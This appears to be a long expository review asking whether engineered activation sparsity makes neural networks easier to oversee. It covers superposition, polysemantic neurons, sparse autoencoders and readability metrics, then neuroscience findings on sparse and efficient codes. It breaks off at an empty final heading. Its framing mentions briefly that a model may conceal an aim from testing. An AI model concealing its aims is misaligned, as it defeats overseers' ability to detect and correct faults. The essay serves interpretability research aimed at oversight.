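# Does engineered activation sparsity make neural networks easier to oversee?

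## Neurons with several meanings, and what an overseer needs from a network

A neural network has activation sparsity when only a small share of its internal units is active on any one input. Some sparsity appears unplanned, but engineers can also build it in with an activation function that switches most units off, a penalty during training, or a design in which only part of the network runs for each piece of input. They most often do this to save computation. AI safety researchers are interested in sparsity because, if only a few units are active at a time, each may come to have one meaning that a person can name and check, which may make the whole network easier to oversee.

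Oversight here means being able to find out what a network is doing, notice when something has gone wrong, and fix it. Testing outputs helps with this, but in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list situations where it falls short: a model may conceal an aim, a test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and a safety guarantee has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from the computation inside it. It needs units of explanation that people can understand, and single neurons, the obvious candidates, are often poor ones.

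### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every token it can look back to, then combines information from those tokens according to the weights. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each token separately.

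An MLP layer takes the residual vector h, computes a = σ(W_in·h + b), and adds W_out·a to the residual stream. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron. The function σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron has two sets of weights. Its row of W_in determines the input pattern that turns it on, and its column of W_out is the vector it adds to the stream when it is on. According to Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical model's parameters and are mainly responsible for extracting properties of the text.

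Another part of the network, LayerNorm, rescales a vector to a standard size. Its output stays the same if every entry in the vector is multiplied or divided by ten. A vector whose activations are all small can therefore come out at the standard size, so a small activation may still matter.

### One neuron, several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in French". A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found apparent examples in the middle layers of language models, including neurons that are active on Python code. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests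 and Korean text. An overseer who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four kinds of text is present, and an engineer who switches it off disturbs the network's processing of all four.

The leading explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if it gives the features overlapping directions, so that each feature is a pattern across neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is present, others appear faintly present too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works out when the benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference, using networks small enough to analyse completely, the smallest of which has two features and room for only one.

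The two features, x₁ and x₂, are each present with probability p, independently of each other. A feature's strength is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 when it is present and is 0 otherwise. The network must encode both strengths in a single hidden number h and then recover them from h.

One option is to store only x₁. The network then recovers x₁ perfectly and always outputs 0 for x₂. When x₂ is present, the squared error is x₂², which averages 1/3, so the expected squared error is p/3.

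The two features can instead share the neuron. If x₁ has weight +1 and x₂ has weight −1, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the features can be read back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h = 0.8 and the readouts are 0.8 and 0, both correct. When x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ is absent, h = −0.5 and the readouts are 0 and 0.5, also correct. The readouts are wrong only when both features are present. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, h = 0.3 and the readouts are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5. In general, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average when both features are present. That happens with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

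Sharing therefore reduces the error by a factor of 1/p compared with leaving a feature out. If each feature appears 5 per cent of the time, the error is about 0.0167 when one is left out and about 0.0008 with sharing, which is twenty times smaller.

This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the readouts would be h and −h, every appearance of x₁ would register as a negative amount of x₂, and sharing would have an error of 2p/3, twice that of forgetting. The zero bias matters less. If the network can add a constant, the best constant for the forgotten feature is its average, p/2, which lowers the error of forgetting to p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05, that is still about nineteen times the error of sharing. Forgetting has the lower error when features are common. At p = 0.9, its error with the best constant is about 0.10, compared with 0.27 for sharing with zero bias.

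Trained networks behave much as the calculations predict. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features of varying importance and 5 hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones, first in opposed pairs, as in the example, and then in more crowded arrangements. A larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions stored two features per dimension over a wide range of rarity. The change from no sharing to sharing was abrupt, which the researchers found hopeful because it implies that superposition is completely absent under some conditions.

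### Rare features and rarely active neurons

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature, which confuses newcomers. It can describe features that are rare in the data, which encourage superposition because they seldom occur together, or a limit on the number of active neurons, which is meant to discourage superposition.

In a layer with many neurons, a feature in superposition usually spreads over several of them, so representing it switches several on. Each of those neurons also serves many other features, so it is on often. A limit or penalty on activity therefore discourages this sharing. Elhage and colleagues found that adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, removed superposition from their toy networks. The networks then made larger errors because they no longer represented features below a certain importance.

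The two kinds of sparsity concern how often features occur and how often neurons are active. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about moderately famous people, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A neuron that was active only for one such person would almost always be inactive. Superposition exploits the difference between the rarity of features and the more frequent activity of neurons. Engineered sparsity tries to remove this difference by making neurons active nearly as rarely as features occur, which requires many more neurons. A cap on activity has a chance of separating features only if the network has spare neurons for them. In the two-feature example, allowing at most one active unit would change nothing, because there is only one unit.

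### Why neurons might have meanings at all

The individual entries of a vector may not mean anything. For example, one could rotate the residual stream, so that every entry became a mixture of the old ones, and adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation. The network would give identical outputs, so there is no reason to expect any particular entry to stand for something, before or after the rotation. Researchers say that such a vector has no privileged basis. The entries of an MLP's hidden layer are special directions, a privileged basis, because ReLU and similar functions act on each entry separately and a rotation would change the result. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these entries. A privileged basis is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons, though in practice they often do not.

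Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the choice of basis matters in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with no engineered sparsity. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the neurons' activations instead of the layer's output, which is those activations multiplied by W_out. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This result undercuts the common assumption that neurons in ordinary models are useless for this kind of analysis, and any gain from engineered sparsity has to be measured against that higher baseline.

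### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons, and Barez and colleagues stress that it remains unconfirmed for large language models. Neurons could instead be polysemantic because features, though no more numerous than neurons, don't line up with them, or because training put two features on one neuron even though another was free.

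Bricken and colleagues give a third possibility that bears directly on engineered sparsity. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict the token correctly a quarter of the time, and otherwise three tokens remain equally likely. Its average cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to reduce, is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens always remain equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, although no features overlap in the sense that superposition requires.

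The same researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and those neurons did not have clean meanings either. They concluded that sparse architectures could not produce fully monosemantic language models and gave up on the approach. Their argument shows only that training can favour mixed neurons when neurons are scarce relative to features. It does not show how many neurons would stay mixed in a much wider network. It does establish that eliminating superposition is not enough to make neurons readable.

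### Two responses

Researchers who want units that each have one meaning can build and train a model so that its own neurons are readable. Alternatively, they can train a model in the ordinary way and then fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the model's activations in terms of a larger set of units.

An SAE approximates an activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ. The vectors dᵢ form a learned dictionary, usually with many more entries than x has dimensions, and each fᵢ measures how strongly entry i is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the fᵢ, so that most of them are zero for any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. Many entries had much clearer meanings than the neurons did. A transcoder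 is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector at one point in the network.

An SAE does not change the original model, so the model loses no capability. But the SAE's dictionary never fully captures the model's activations, and it is hard to know whether an entry corresponds to anything the model itself uses. Making the model's own neurons readable largely removes that doubt, because those neurons carry out the computation. However, the model may then perform worse or need more computation.

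The main ways of building sparsity in are these:

- ReLU sets every negative input to a neuron to exactly zero, and a sparsity penalty in training can push more neurons to zero.
- The softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a competition among all the neurons in the layer, so that strong ones suppress weak ones.
- Top-k activation keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero.
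- A mixture of experts (MoE) divides the MLP layer into many small networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.
- Sparse attention lets each token draw on only a few other tokens.
- Weight sparsity sets most connections to zero permanently. It limits which units can influence each other, and does not by itself limit how many are active.

### What "easier to oversee" would have to mean

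A network whose neurons have tidy labels is not yet a network that someone can oversee. Four tests separate the two.

1. Description: a person can say what a single unit responds to, and what it does when active.
2. Coverage: the descriptions account for all of the computation, or at least for a known and large part of it.
3. Faithfulness: the descriptions match what the network actually computes, so that changing a unit has the effect its description implies.
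4. Use: someone who has the descriptions can detect or correct a fault that they would otherwise have missed.

The tests draw on published criteria. Bricken and colleagues ask that people can interpret when a feature is active, that its downstream effects match that interpretation, and that the features together explain a significant part of the layer. Barez and colleagues propose judging any interpretability method on five dimensions: whether it attributes behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its results are stable across runs, whether the components it identifies are causally responsible, and whether people can understand and use the result.

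Coverage deserves more attention than it usually gets. Elhage and colleagues thought removing superposition would help safety by making it possible to list every feature, because only a full list supports a statement such as "no feature of this kind takes part in that decision". Being able to read ninety neurons out of a hundred helps a researcher explore a model, but it helps an auditor much less, because the one bad mechanism the auditor is looking for may involve the other ten. Barez and colleagues estimate that the circuits researchers find (sets of units and connections that together produce a behaviour) typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

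Even when every part of a network has a description, the descriptions may not be faithful. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability researchers often pay more attention to showing that their explanations are understandable than to checking that they are true, which rewards persuasive explanations over correct ones. An overseer with a plausible but false account of a network may be worse off than one who knows they have no account.

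### How researchers measure readability

The oldest measure is human judgement. Raters read the pieces of text on which a neuron is most active and judge whether they have something in common. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used a randomised, blinded experiment to count the neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis. Looking only at the top examples can mislead, because a neuron's strongest activations can look uniform while its weaker ones are mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons in ordinary models were about as distinguishable as transcoder features at the top of their activation range, but clearly less so across the whole range.

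Human judgement is also slow. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 239,616 MLP neurons by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). At two minutes per neuron, one person would need about 8,000 hours to judge them all. Most recent work therefore gives the task to a language model and reports an automated interpretation score. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests 100 neurons drawn at random. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new examples activate the neuron, when 10 do and 10 do not. The score is the average share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect descriptions give 1.

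Such a score takes little work to produce, can be repeated and, unlike a rater's impression, tests a prediction. But Korznikov and colleagues pick the 10 active examples in proportion to their strength, so the score still favours strong activations. Concise descriptions can predict strong activations even in ordinary large models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues in which such descriptions do so for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

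The even split between active and silent examples also makes the descriptions look more accurate than they are. Suppose 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active at a time, so that an average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. A description that matches every active example and wrongly matches 5 per cent of the silent ones would score 0.975, but using it to predict the neuron's activity on ordinary text would produce about fifty false alarms for each correct detection. The score also covers only what activates a neuron, so a description could score perfectly and still leave the neuron's effect on the output unexplained.

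A k-sparse probe starts with a concept. Researchers label text for some property, then train a linear classifier to detect the property from the activations of at most k neurons. If k = 1 is enough, one neuron tracks the property closely. Gurnee and colleagues ran such probes for more than 100 properties on seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The method can find only concepts that researchers have thought to test, and its results depend heavily on the counterexamples. For example, a probe that learns to tell politicians' names from random words may have found a neuron that responds to people in general.

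High probe accuracy can also mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed ordinary models for 1,500 two-word phrases. The best single neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the text on which each chosen neuron was most active almost never contained the target phrase, so the neurons carried information about the phrases without representing them. For transcoder features, the most activating text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases.

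Circuit size measures how much of a network a person would have to understand to explain one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set their models 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that still performed well with every other unit frozen at its average value, then counted the connections in that part. This count means little unless the circuit produces the behaviour, so researchers also report a faithfulness score. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, the score is (C − E)/(M − E), where M is the performance of the whole model, C is the performance of the circuit with everything else frozen, and E is the performance with everything frozen. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole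 model. They also report "completeness", which applies the same formula to the model with the circuit frozen and has an ideal value of 0. Barez and colleagues instead use "completeness" to mean coverage, so in their usage more is better.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they supplemented it by working through three circuits by hand, which took a researcher roughly a day each. A small circuit may consist of units that nobody can describe, and it covers only one task, usually an easy one. Its size also depends on the tools used to analyze the network. Arora and colleagues found a hundredfold difference in circuit size between activations and outputs in a single model whose weights never changed. Comparing a sparse model with a dense one is therefore informative only if both are analyzed in the same units and searched equally well for circuits.

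None of these measures covers the fourth test. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring it by what they call debugging utility. This is the share of errors that people fix with the explanation minus the share they fix without it. Such studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may make no sense to a specialist in another field.

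## What neuroscience found about sparse and efficient codes

Neuroscientists studied what single neurons represent decades before anyone asked this about artificial networks, and they too found some neurons with an obvious meaning and many without one. Much of their theory starts from the brain's limited energy supply and limited number of nerve fibres. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, neurons represent sensory input as economically as they can. One way to do this is to keep most neurons silent, so this research bears directly on whether sparsity gives neurons clear meanings.

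### Economy of impulses

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode incoming messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the unused share of a pathway's capacity, 1 − H/C, where H is the number of bits per second the pathway carries and C is the most it could carry. Barlow treated a nerve fibre as binary, either carrying an impulse (also called a spike) or not in each short interval. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average then gives the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses.

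He illustrated this with a relay that has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Both inputs are infrequent, and B almost never arrives without A. Suppose that in 1,000 intervals, nothing arrives in 909, A arrives alone in 50, A and B arrive together in 40, and B arrives alone in one. The economical code uses neither output when nothing arrives, X for A alone, Y for A and B together, and both outputs for the rarest case, B alone. The outputs then carry 92 impulses, compared with 131 on the inputs, and no information is lost.

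Y is now active exactly when B is present, which is easy to describe. X is active when exactly one of A and B is present. Someone who tested X with A and B separately would conclude that it responds to either, and would be puzzled when it stayed silent when both were present. Barlow predicted that neurons would often correspond to complex features like this, which need not be simple in physical or anatomical terms. An economical code can therefore give a unit a definite meaning that is hard to guess.

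Adding fibres also reduces the number of impulses needed. By Barlow's capacity formula, carrying 10 bits per interval takes an average of 5 impulses with 10 fibres, about 1.3 with 100 fibres and about 0.9 with 1,000. Since the sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, he speculated that very few neurons, perhaps only one, might represent all of a person's current experience. With a million cells and ten impulses a second, each cell would be active about once a day. *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) later turned this speculation into the principle that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

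### Sparse coding of natural images

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether sparseness could explain what neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Simple cells, in the first cortical area that handles vision, each respond to edges and bars at one place in the visual field, one orientation and one scale. Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of units with all three properties.

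Their model describes a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ, which are small patterns that the model learns. The weights aᵢ change from patch to patch, and the model minimises

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting its strength and σ a scaling constant. The researchers tried several penalty functions S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results. All of them make it cheaper to concentrate activity in a few weights. Two weights of 1 have the same sum of squares as a single weight of 1.41, but with the logarithmic penalty they cost 1.39 and the single weight costs 1.10.

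With S(x) = |x|, this is essentially the objective researchers now use to train sparse autoencoders on language models. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field solved for the best weights separately for each image, while a sparse autoencoder computes its entries in one pass.

They trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the functions were localised, oriented and selective for scale. They resembled simple cells in some detail. Their average range of spatial frequencies was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 in the cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2. The activity was much sparser than with random basis functions. Its kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie near zero and a few are large, was 20 instead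 of 7.0, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the images' variance. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and has no sparseness term, gave patterns spread across the whole patch.

The model also recovered the true components of artificial images, each built from a few patterns, even when the patterns overlapped. This is probably the best early evidence that a sparseness penalty can find meaningful units. The result depends on each image consisting of a few items from a large stock. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have this property. They left open whether the same approach could explain the more complicated responses of neurons further along the visual pathway.

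### What a spike costs

Barlow valued economy mainly because it organises information. Later work measured how much energy signalling uses. A neuron that fires needs energy to pump ions back across its membrane, and so do the neurons that receive the signal. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates that in rodent grey matter, spikes account for 47 per cent of the energy used for signalling and their effects on receiving neurons for 34 per cent.

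Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled these figures up to the larger neurons of the human cortex. He estimated that one spike consumes 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The energy left over from the cortex's other needs supports an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes per second and all other neurons are silent, 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. When he chose every uncertain value so that spikes would use less energy, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about 1 neuron in 53.

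Part of this calculation has since turned out to be wrong. The 2001 budget assumed that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, a figure taken from the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24, measured in mammalian neurons, and spikes' share of signalling energy fell from 47 to 21 per cent. *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* rejects Lennie's estimate of under 1 per cent on these grounds. But the correction applies only to the spike's passage through the neuron, which is roughly 40 per cent of Lennie's cost per spike. Scaling that part down changes his figure from 1 in 312 to about 1 in 220, which is still under 1 per cent, and his other assumptions matter more.

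The energy argument is therefore a good reason to expect few active neurons. Energy limits how many spikes a brain can produce, but we can't infer from that limit what each spike represents.

### Two measures of sparseness

Population sparseness concerns one stimulus and many neurons: a code is sparse in this sense if each stimulus activates a small share of the neurons. Lifetime sparseness concerns one neuron and many stimuli: a neuron is sparse in this sense if few stimuli activate it. Since firing rates are graded, researchers often use a formula from Treves and Rolls instead of counting active neurons:

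a = (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)

The rᵢ are the firing rates of n neurons in response to one stimulus for population sparseness, or of one neuron in response to n stimuli for lifetime sparseness. The code is sparser when a is lower. If all the active neurons fire at the same rate, a is the fraction of neurons that are active. With four neurons firing at 8, 2, 0 and 0 spikes per second, the mean is 2.5, the mean square is 17, and a = 6.25/17 ≈ 0.37. This is between the values for one active neuron in four (0.25) and two equally active neurons in four (0.5), because one neuron responds strongly and another weakly.

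A code can be sparse by one of these measures but not by the other. Suppose that one of the four neurons fires at 8 spikes per second for every image and the others never fire. Population sparseness is then 0.25 for each image, the lowest value possible with four neurons, but the active neuron's lifetime value is 1 and its activity carries no information about the image. In an artificial network, top-k activation fixes how many units are active for each input, while training determines how often each unit is active across inputs.

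### Two active neurons, twenty meanings each

A code can be sparse by both measures even if no neuron has a single meaning. For example, 100 neurons can represent 1,000 concepts if each concept activates a different pair of neurons, since there are 4,950 possible pairs. When one concept is present, only two neurons are active, so a = 0.02. Each neuron belongs to 20 of the 1,000 pairs on average, so if the concepts are equally common, it is active about 2 per cent of the time and its lifetime value is also about 0.02. Yet an observer who sees only that one neuron is active cannot tell which of about 20 concepts is present.

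In general, if each of M concepts activates k of N neurons, each neuron responds to kM/N concepts on average, while the share of neurons active at a time is k/N, which does not depend on M. Using all 4,950 pairs would raise the number of meanings per neuron from 20 to 99 without changing either measure of sparseness. Representing the original 1,000 concepts with only one meaning per neuron would take at least 1,000 neurons.

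The pair code is a simple case of superposition and has the usual problem of interference. When two concepts that share no neurons are present, four neurons are active, forming six pairs. Two of those pairs correctly indicate the concepts present. About a fifth of all pairs are assigned to a concept, so the other four pairs falsely indicate an average of 0.8 concepts.

### Selective neurons in people and flies

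The most striking evidence for neurons with one meaning comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. In 2005, Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in this region for medical reasons. One neuron responded to various photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Researchers call such neurons concept cells or, half seriously, "grandmother cells". Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues note in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that these cells have long puzzled researchers who believe the brain spreads each concept over many neurons.

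These cells are clearly selective, but recordings can't show that any of them has only one meaning, because nobody can test a patient on everything the patient knows. In the pair code, for example, each neuron has about 20 meanings among the 1,000 concepts. If an experimenter tested one of these neurons on 50 concepts drawn at random, it would respond to one of them on average. Among neurons that responded to anything at all, nearly 60 per cent would respond to exactly one concept and look like concept cells. Anyone who judges an artificial neuron from a small sample of text risks the same mistake.

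Fruit flies provide evidence that sparseness affects behaviour. Their mushroom body, a brain region that learns about odours, contains neurons called Kenyon cells. *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (Prisco, Deimel and colleagues, 2021) describes these cells as responding sparsely to complex odours. A single large inhibitory neuron, APL, suppresses their activity. When Lin and colleagues disrupted this inhibition in 2014, more Kenyon cells responded to each odour, and the responses to different odours became more alike. The flies could no longer learn to tell similar odours apart, though they could still learn to distinguish dissimilar ones.

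Work on fly larvae complicates the account a little. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that silencing APL made larvae worse at learning to associate an odour with sugar, a task that doesn't obviously require telling odours apart. Activating APL more strongly, which should silence the Kenyon cells, also impaired this learning. The larvae's ordinary preferences for the odour and the sugar did not change. The researchers suggest that even this task may require separating the odour from its background.

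A sparse code can be very useful to a fly without its individual Kenyon cells having meanings. Whittington and colleagues cite evidence that these cells receive something close to a random mixture of the incoming signals. Sparseness helps the fly by reducing the overlap between the sets of cells that respond to different odours. If two odours each activate a random half of the cells, half of the cells active for one are also active for the other, but at 5 per cent activity, only one in twenty are.

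### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and flexible behaviour, respond to combinations of task variables. Rigotti and colleagues called this property mixed selectivity in a 2013 analysis of recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could read each aspect of the task from the population as a whole, even after removing each individual neuron's selectivity for that aspect from the data. The combined responses were also less varied on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the animals were using that variety.

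A small example shows why nonlinear mixing is useful. Let a = 1 if a picture shows a face and 0 otherwise, and let b = 1 if the current rule is "reversed" and 0 otherwise. The animal should press a lever when exactly one of the two is 1. Suppose that one neuron codes a, another codes b, and a downstream neuron adds them with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c. The total must be positive for (1,0) and (0,1), and adding those two totals gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It must be negative for (0,0) and (1,1), and adding those gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No weights can satisfy both. If a third neuron is active only when a and b are both 1, the downstream neuron can compute a + b − 2ab, which gives the right answer. A third neuron that computed a + b would not help, because the downstream neuron can already get that sum from the first two. Only nonlinear mixing helps, which is why *The prefrontal cortex encodes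 task-identity information* describes it as allowing simple readout of complex behaviour.

Researchers still dispute how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both cortical areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes a number-comparison task in which some prefrontal neurons coded only number or only the decision, while others coded combinations. The cortex therefore seems to contain both specialized and mixed neurons.

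Recordings from mouse visual cortex raise a different problem for efficient coding. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed natural images, and ranked the independent dimensions of the neurons' combined response by variance. The variance of the nth dimension fell roughly as 1/n. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar pattern in macaques, but from only 166 neurons. A code with no redundancy would spread variance evenly across dimensions, and *The fractal brain* places the observed pattern between that extreme and a robust, partly redundant code. If the 1/n rule holds over 1,000 dimensions, the top ten contain 39 per cent of the variance and the last 900 contain 31 per cent, so an account of only the strongest dimensions would miss much of it. This result is not evidence against selective neurons,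 because the ranking would be the same however the dimensions were divided among neurons.

Spanne and Jörntell made the most direct attack on sparse coding as a general principle in 2015. They argued that its supporters neglect its drawbacks, above all poorer generalisation, and that the experimental support is weaker than most researchers assume. In an extreme case, an animal with a separate neuron for each kind of berry could learn that one kind is poisonous without learning anything about a similar kind. With overlapping codes, some of what it learned would carry over to the similar kind. They also argued that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses can provide the learning speed and memory capacity that others had credited to sparseness alone.

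### When an energy cost separates factors

Under certain conditions, neurons that minimize energy use will provably each represent a single factor. Whittington and colleagues assume that a neuron's activity can't be negative, which is true of firing rates, and they measure energy as the average sum of squared activities. Suppose that two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. If each has its own neuron, the activities are e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, where the added 1 keeps them from going below zero. Each neuron's average squared activity is its variance, 1/3, plus its squared mean, 1, so the total energy is about 2.67.

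If a rotation mixes the factors so that the neurons compute 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, the variances stay the same, but each sum can fall as low as −1.4, so each neuron needs a constant of 1.4. The energy rises by 72 per cent, to 0.67 + 2 × 1.96 = 4.59. Separate neurons use less energy because each neuron's constant only has to offset the lowest value of one factor, not two.

In simulations with six independent factors, Whittington and colleagues found that small networks separated the factors only when non-negativity was combined with penalties on activity and weights. Sparsity constraints did not separate them, and the researchers conclude that ReLU helps by preventing negative activity, not by making activity sparse. In deeper networks that had to undo a nonlinear distortion of the input, the factors stayed mixed in the early layers and were separated in the later ones.

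The result on sparsity seems to contradict Olshausen and Field, whose sparseness penalty did recover the components of their artificial images. The results may differ because the factors were distributed differently. For example, one pair of units could code two factors, e₁ and e₂, separately, while another pair codes the mixtures u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Activity can be negative, and the penalty is on its absolute value. If the factors are uniformly distributed and always present, the penalty averages 1.00 for the separate units and 0.94 for the mixed ones, so it slightly favours mixing. If the factors are rare and occur one at a time, the penalty is 41 per cent higher for the mixed units. A sparsity penalty can therefore be expected to separate factors that are themselves sparse.

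A correction to the paper limits its main theorem to neurons whose activity is a linear function of the factors, which excludes ReLU units. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four neurons, which compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Each neuron depends on both factors, but the code uses half the energy of the best linear code because no neuron needs a constant. Replacing u and v with e₁ and e₂ makes each neuron depend on only one factor but leaves the energy unchanged, so minimizing energy does not favor the readable code in this case. For nonlinear networks, the support for the theory comes from simulations.

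The theorem also assumes independent factors, which are rare in practice. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that two factors can be correlated and still get separate neurons, provided that their extreme values can occur together. If e₁ and e₂ can both be −1 at once, a neuron that adds them needs a constant of 2 to keep its activity nonnegative, which adds 4 to the energy. Two separate neurons need constants of 1 each, which add 2 in total. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, because the two factors are never both near −1 in the data, the mixed neuron's constant adds only 1.44, and (setting correlations aside) mixing uses less energy.

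Dorrell and colleagues could switch the best linear code from separate to mixed by deleting a single data point. They found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where the pixel was within that region. Removing the corners of the joint range made neurons strongly mix the two variables. Removing the diagonal changed the data more drastically but did not have this effect. Their exact theory requires perfect reconstruction, which explains why one point can matter so much. When they allowed some error, very improbable points no longer affected the best code.

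Their account also explains a discrepancy between two experiments on grid cells, neurons that are active at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Rewards left the cells' spatial code intact in one experiment, but in the other the cells' pattern shifted towards the rewards. Reward and position were correlated in both, but only the second experiment made some combinations of the two impossible. Simulated networks fit this explanation, keeping position and reward in separate neurons as long as some training rooms had randomly placed rewards and mixing them only when every room had fixed ones.

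Some neurons may appear to mix features only because of what researchers choose to measure. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron came to code for one object. When they left one object out of their analysis, the neurons that coded for it appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. A neuron in a language model might look polysemantic for the same reason, if it codes for a feature that researchers haven't considered.

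### What carries over to artificial networks

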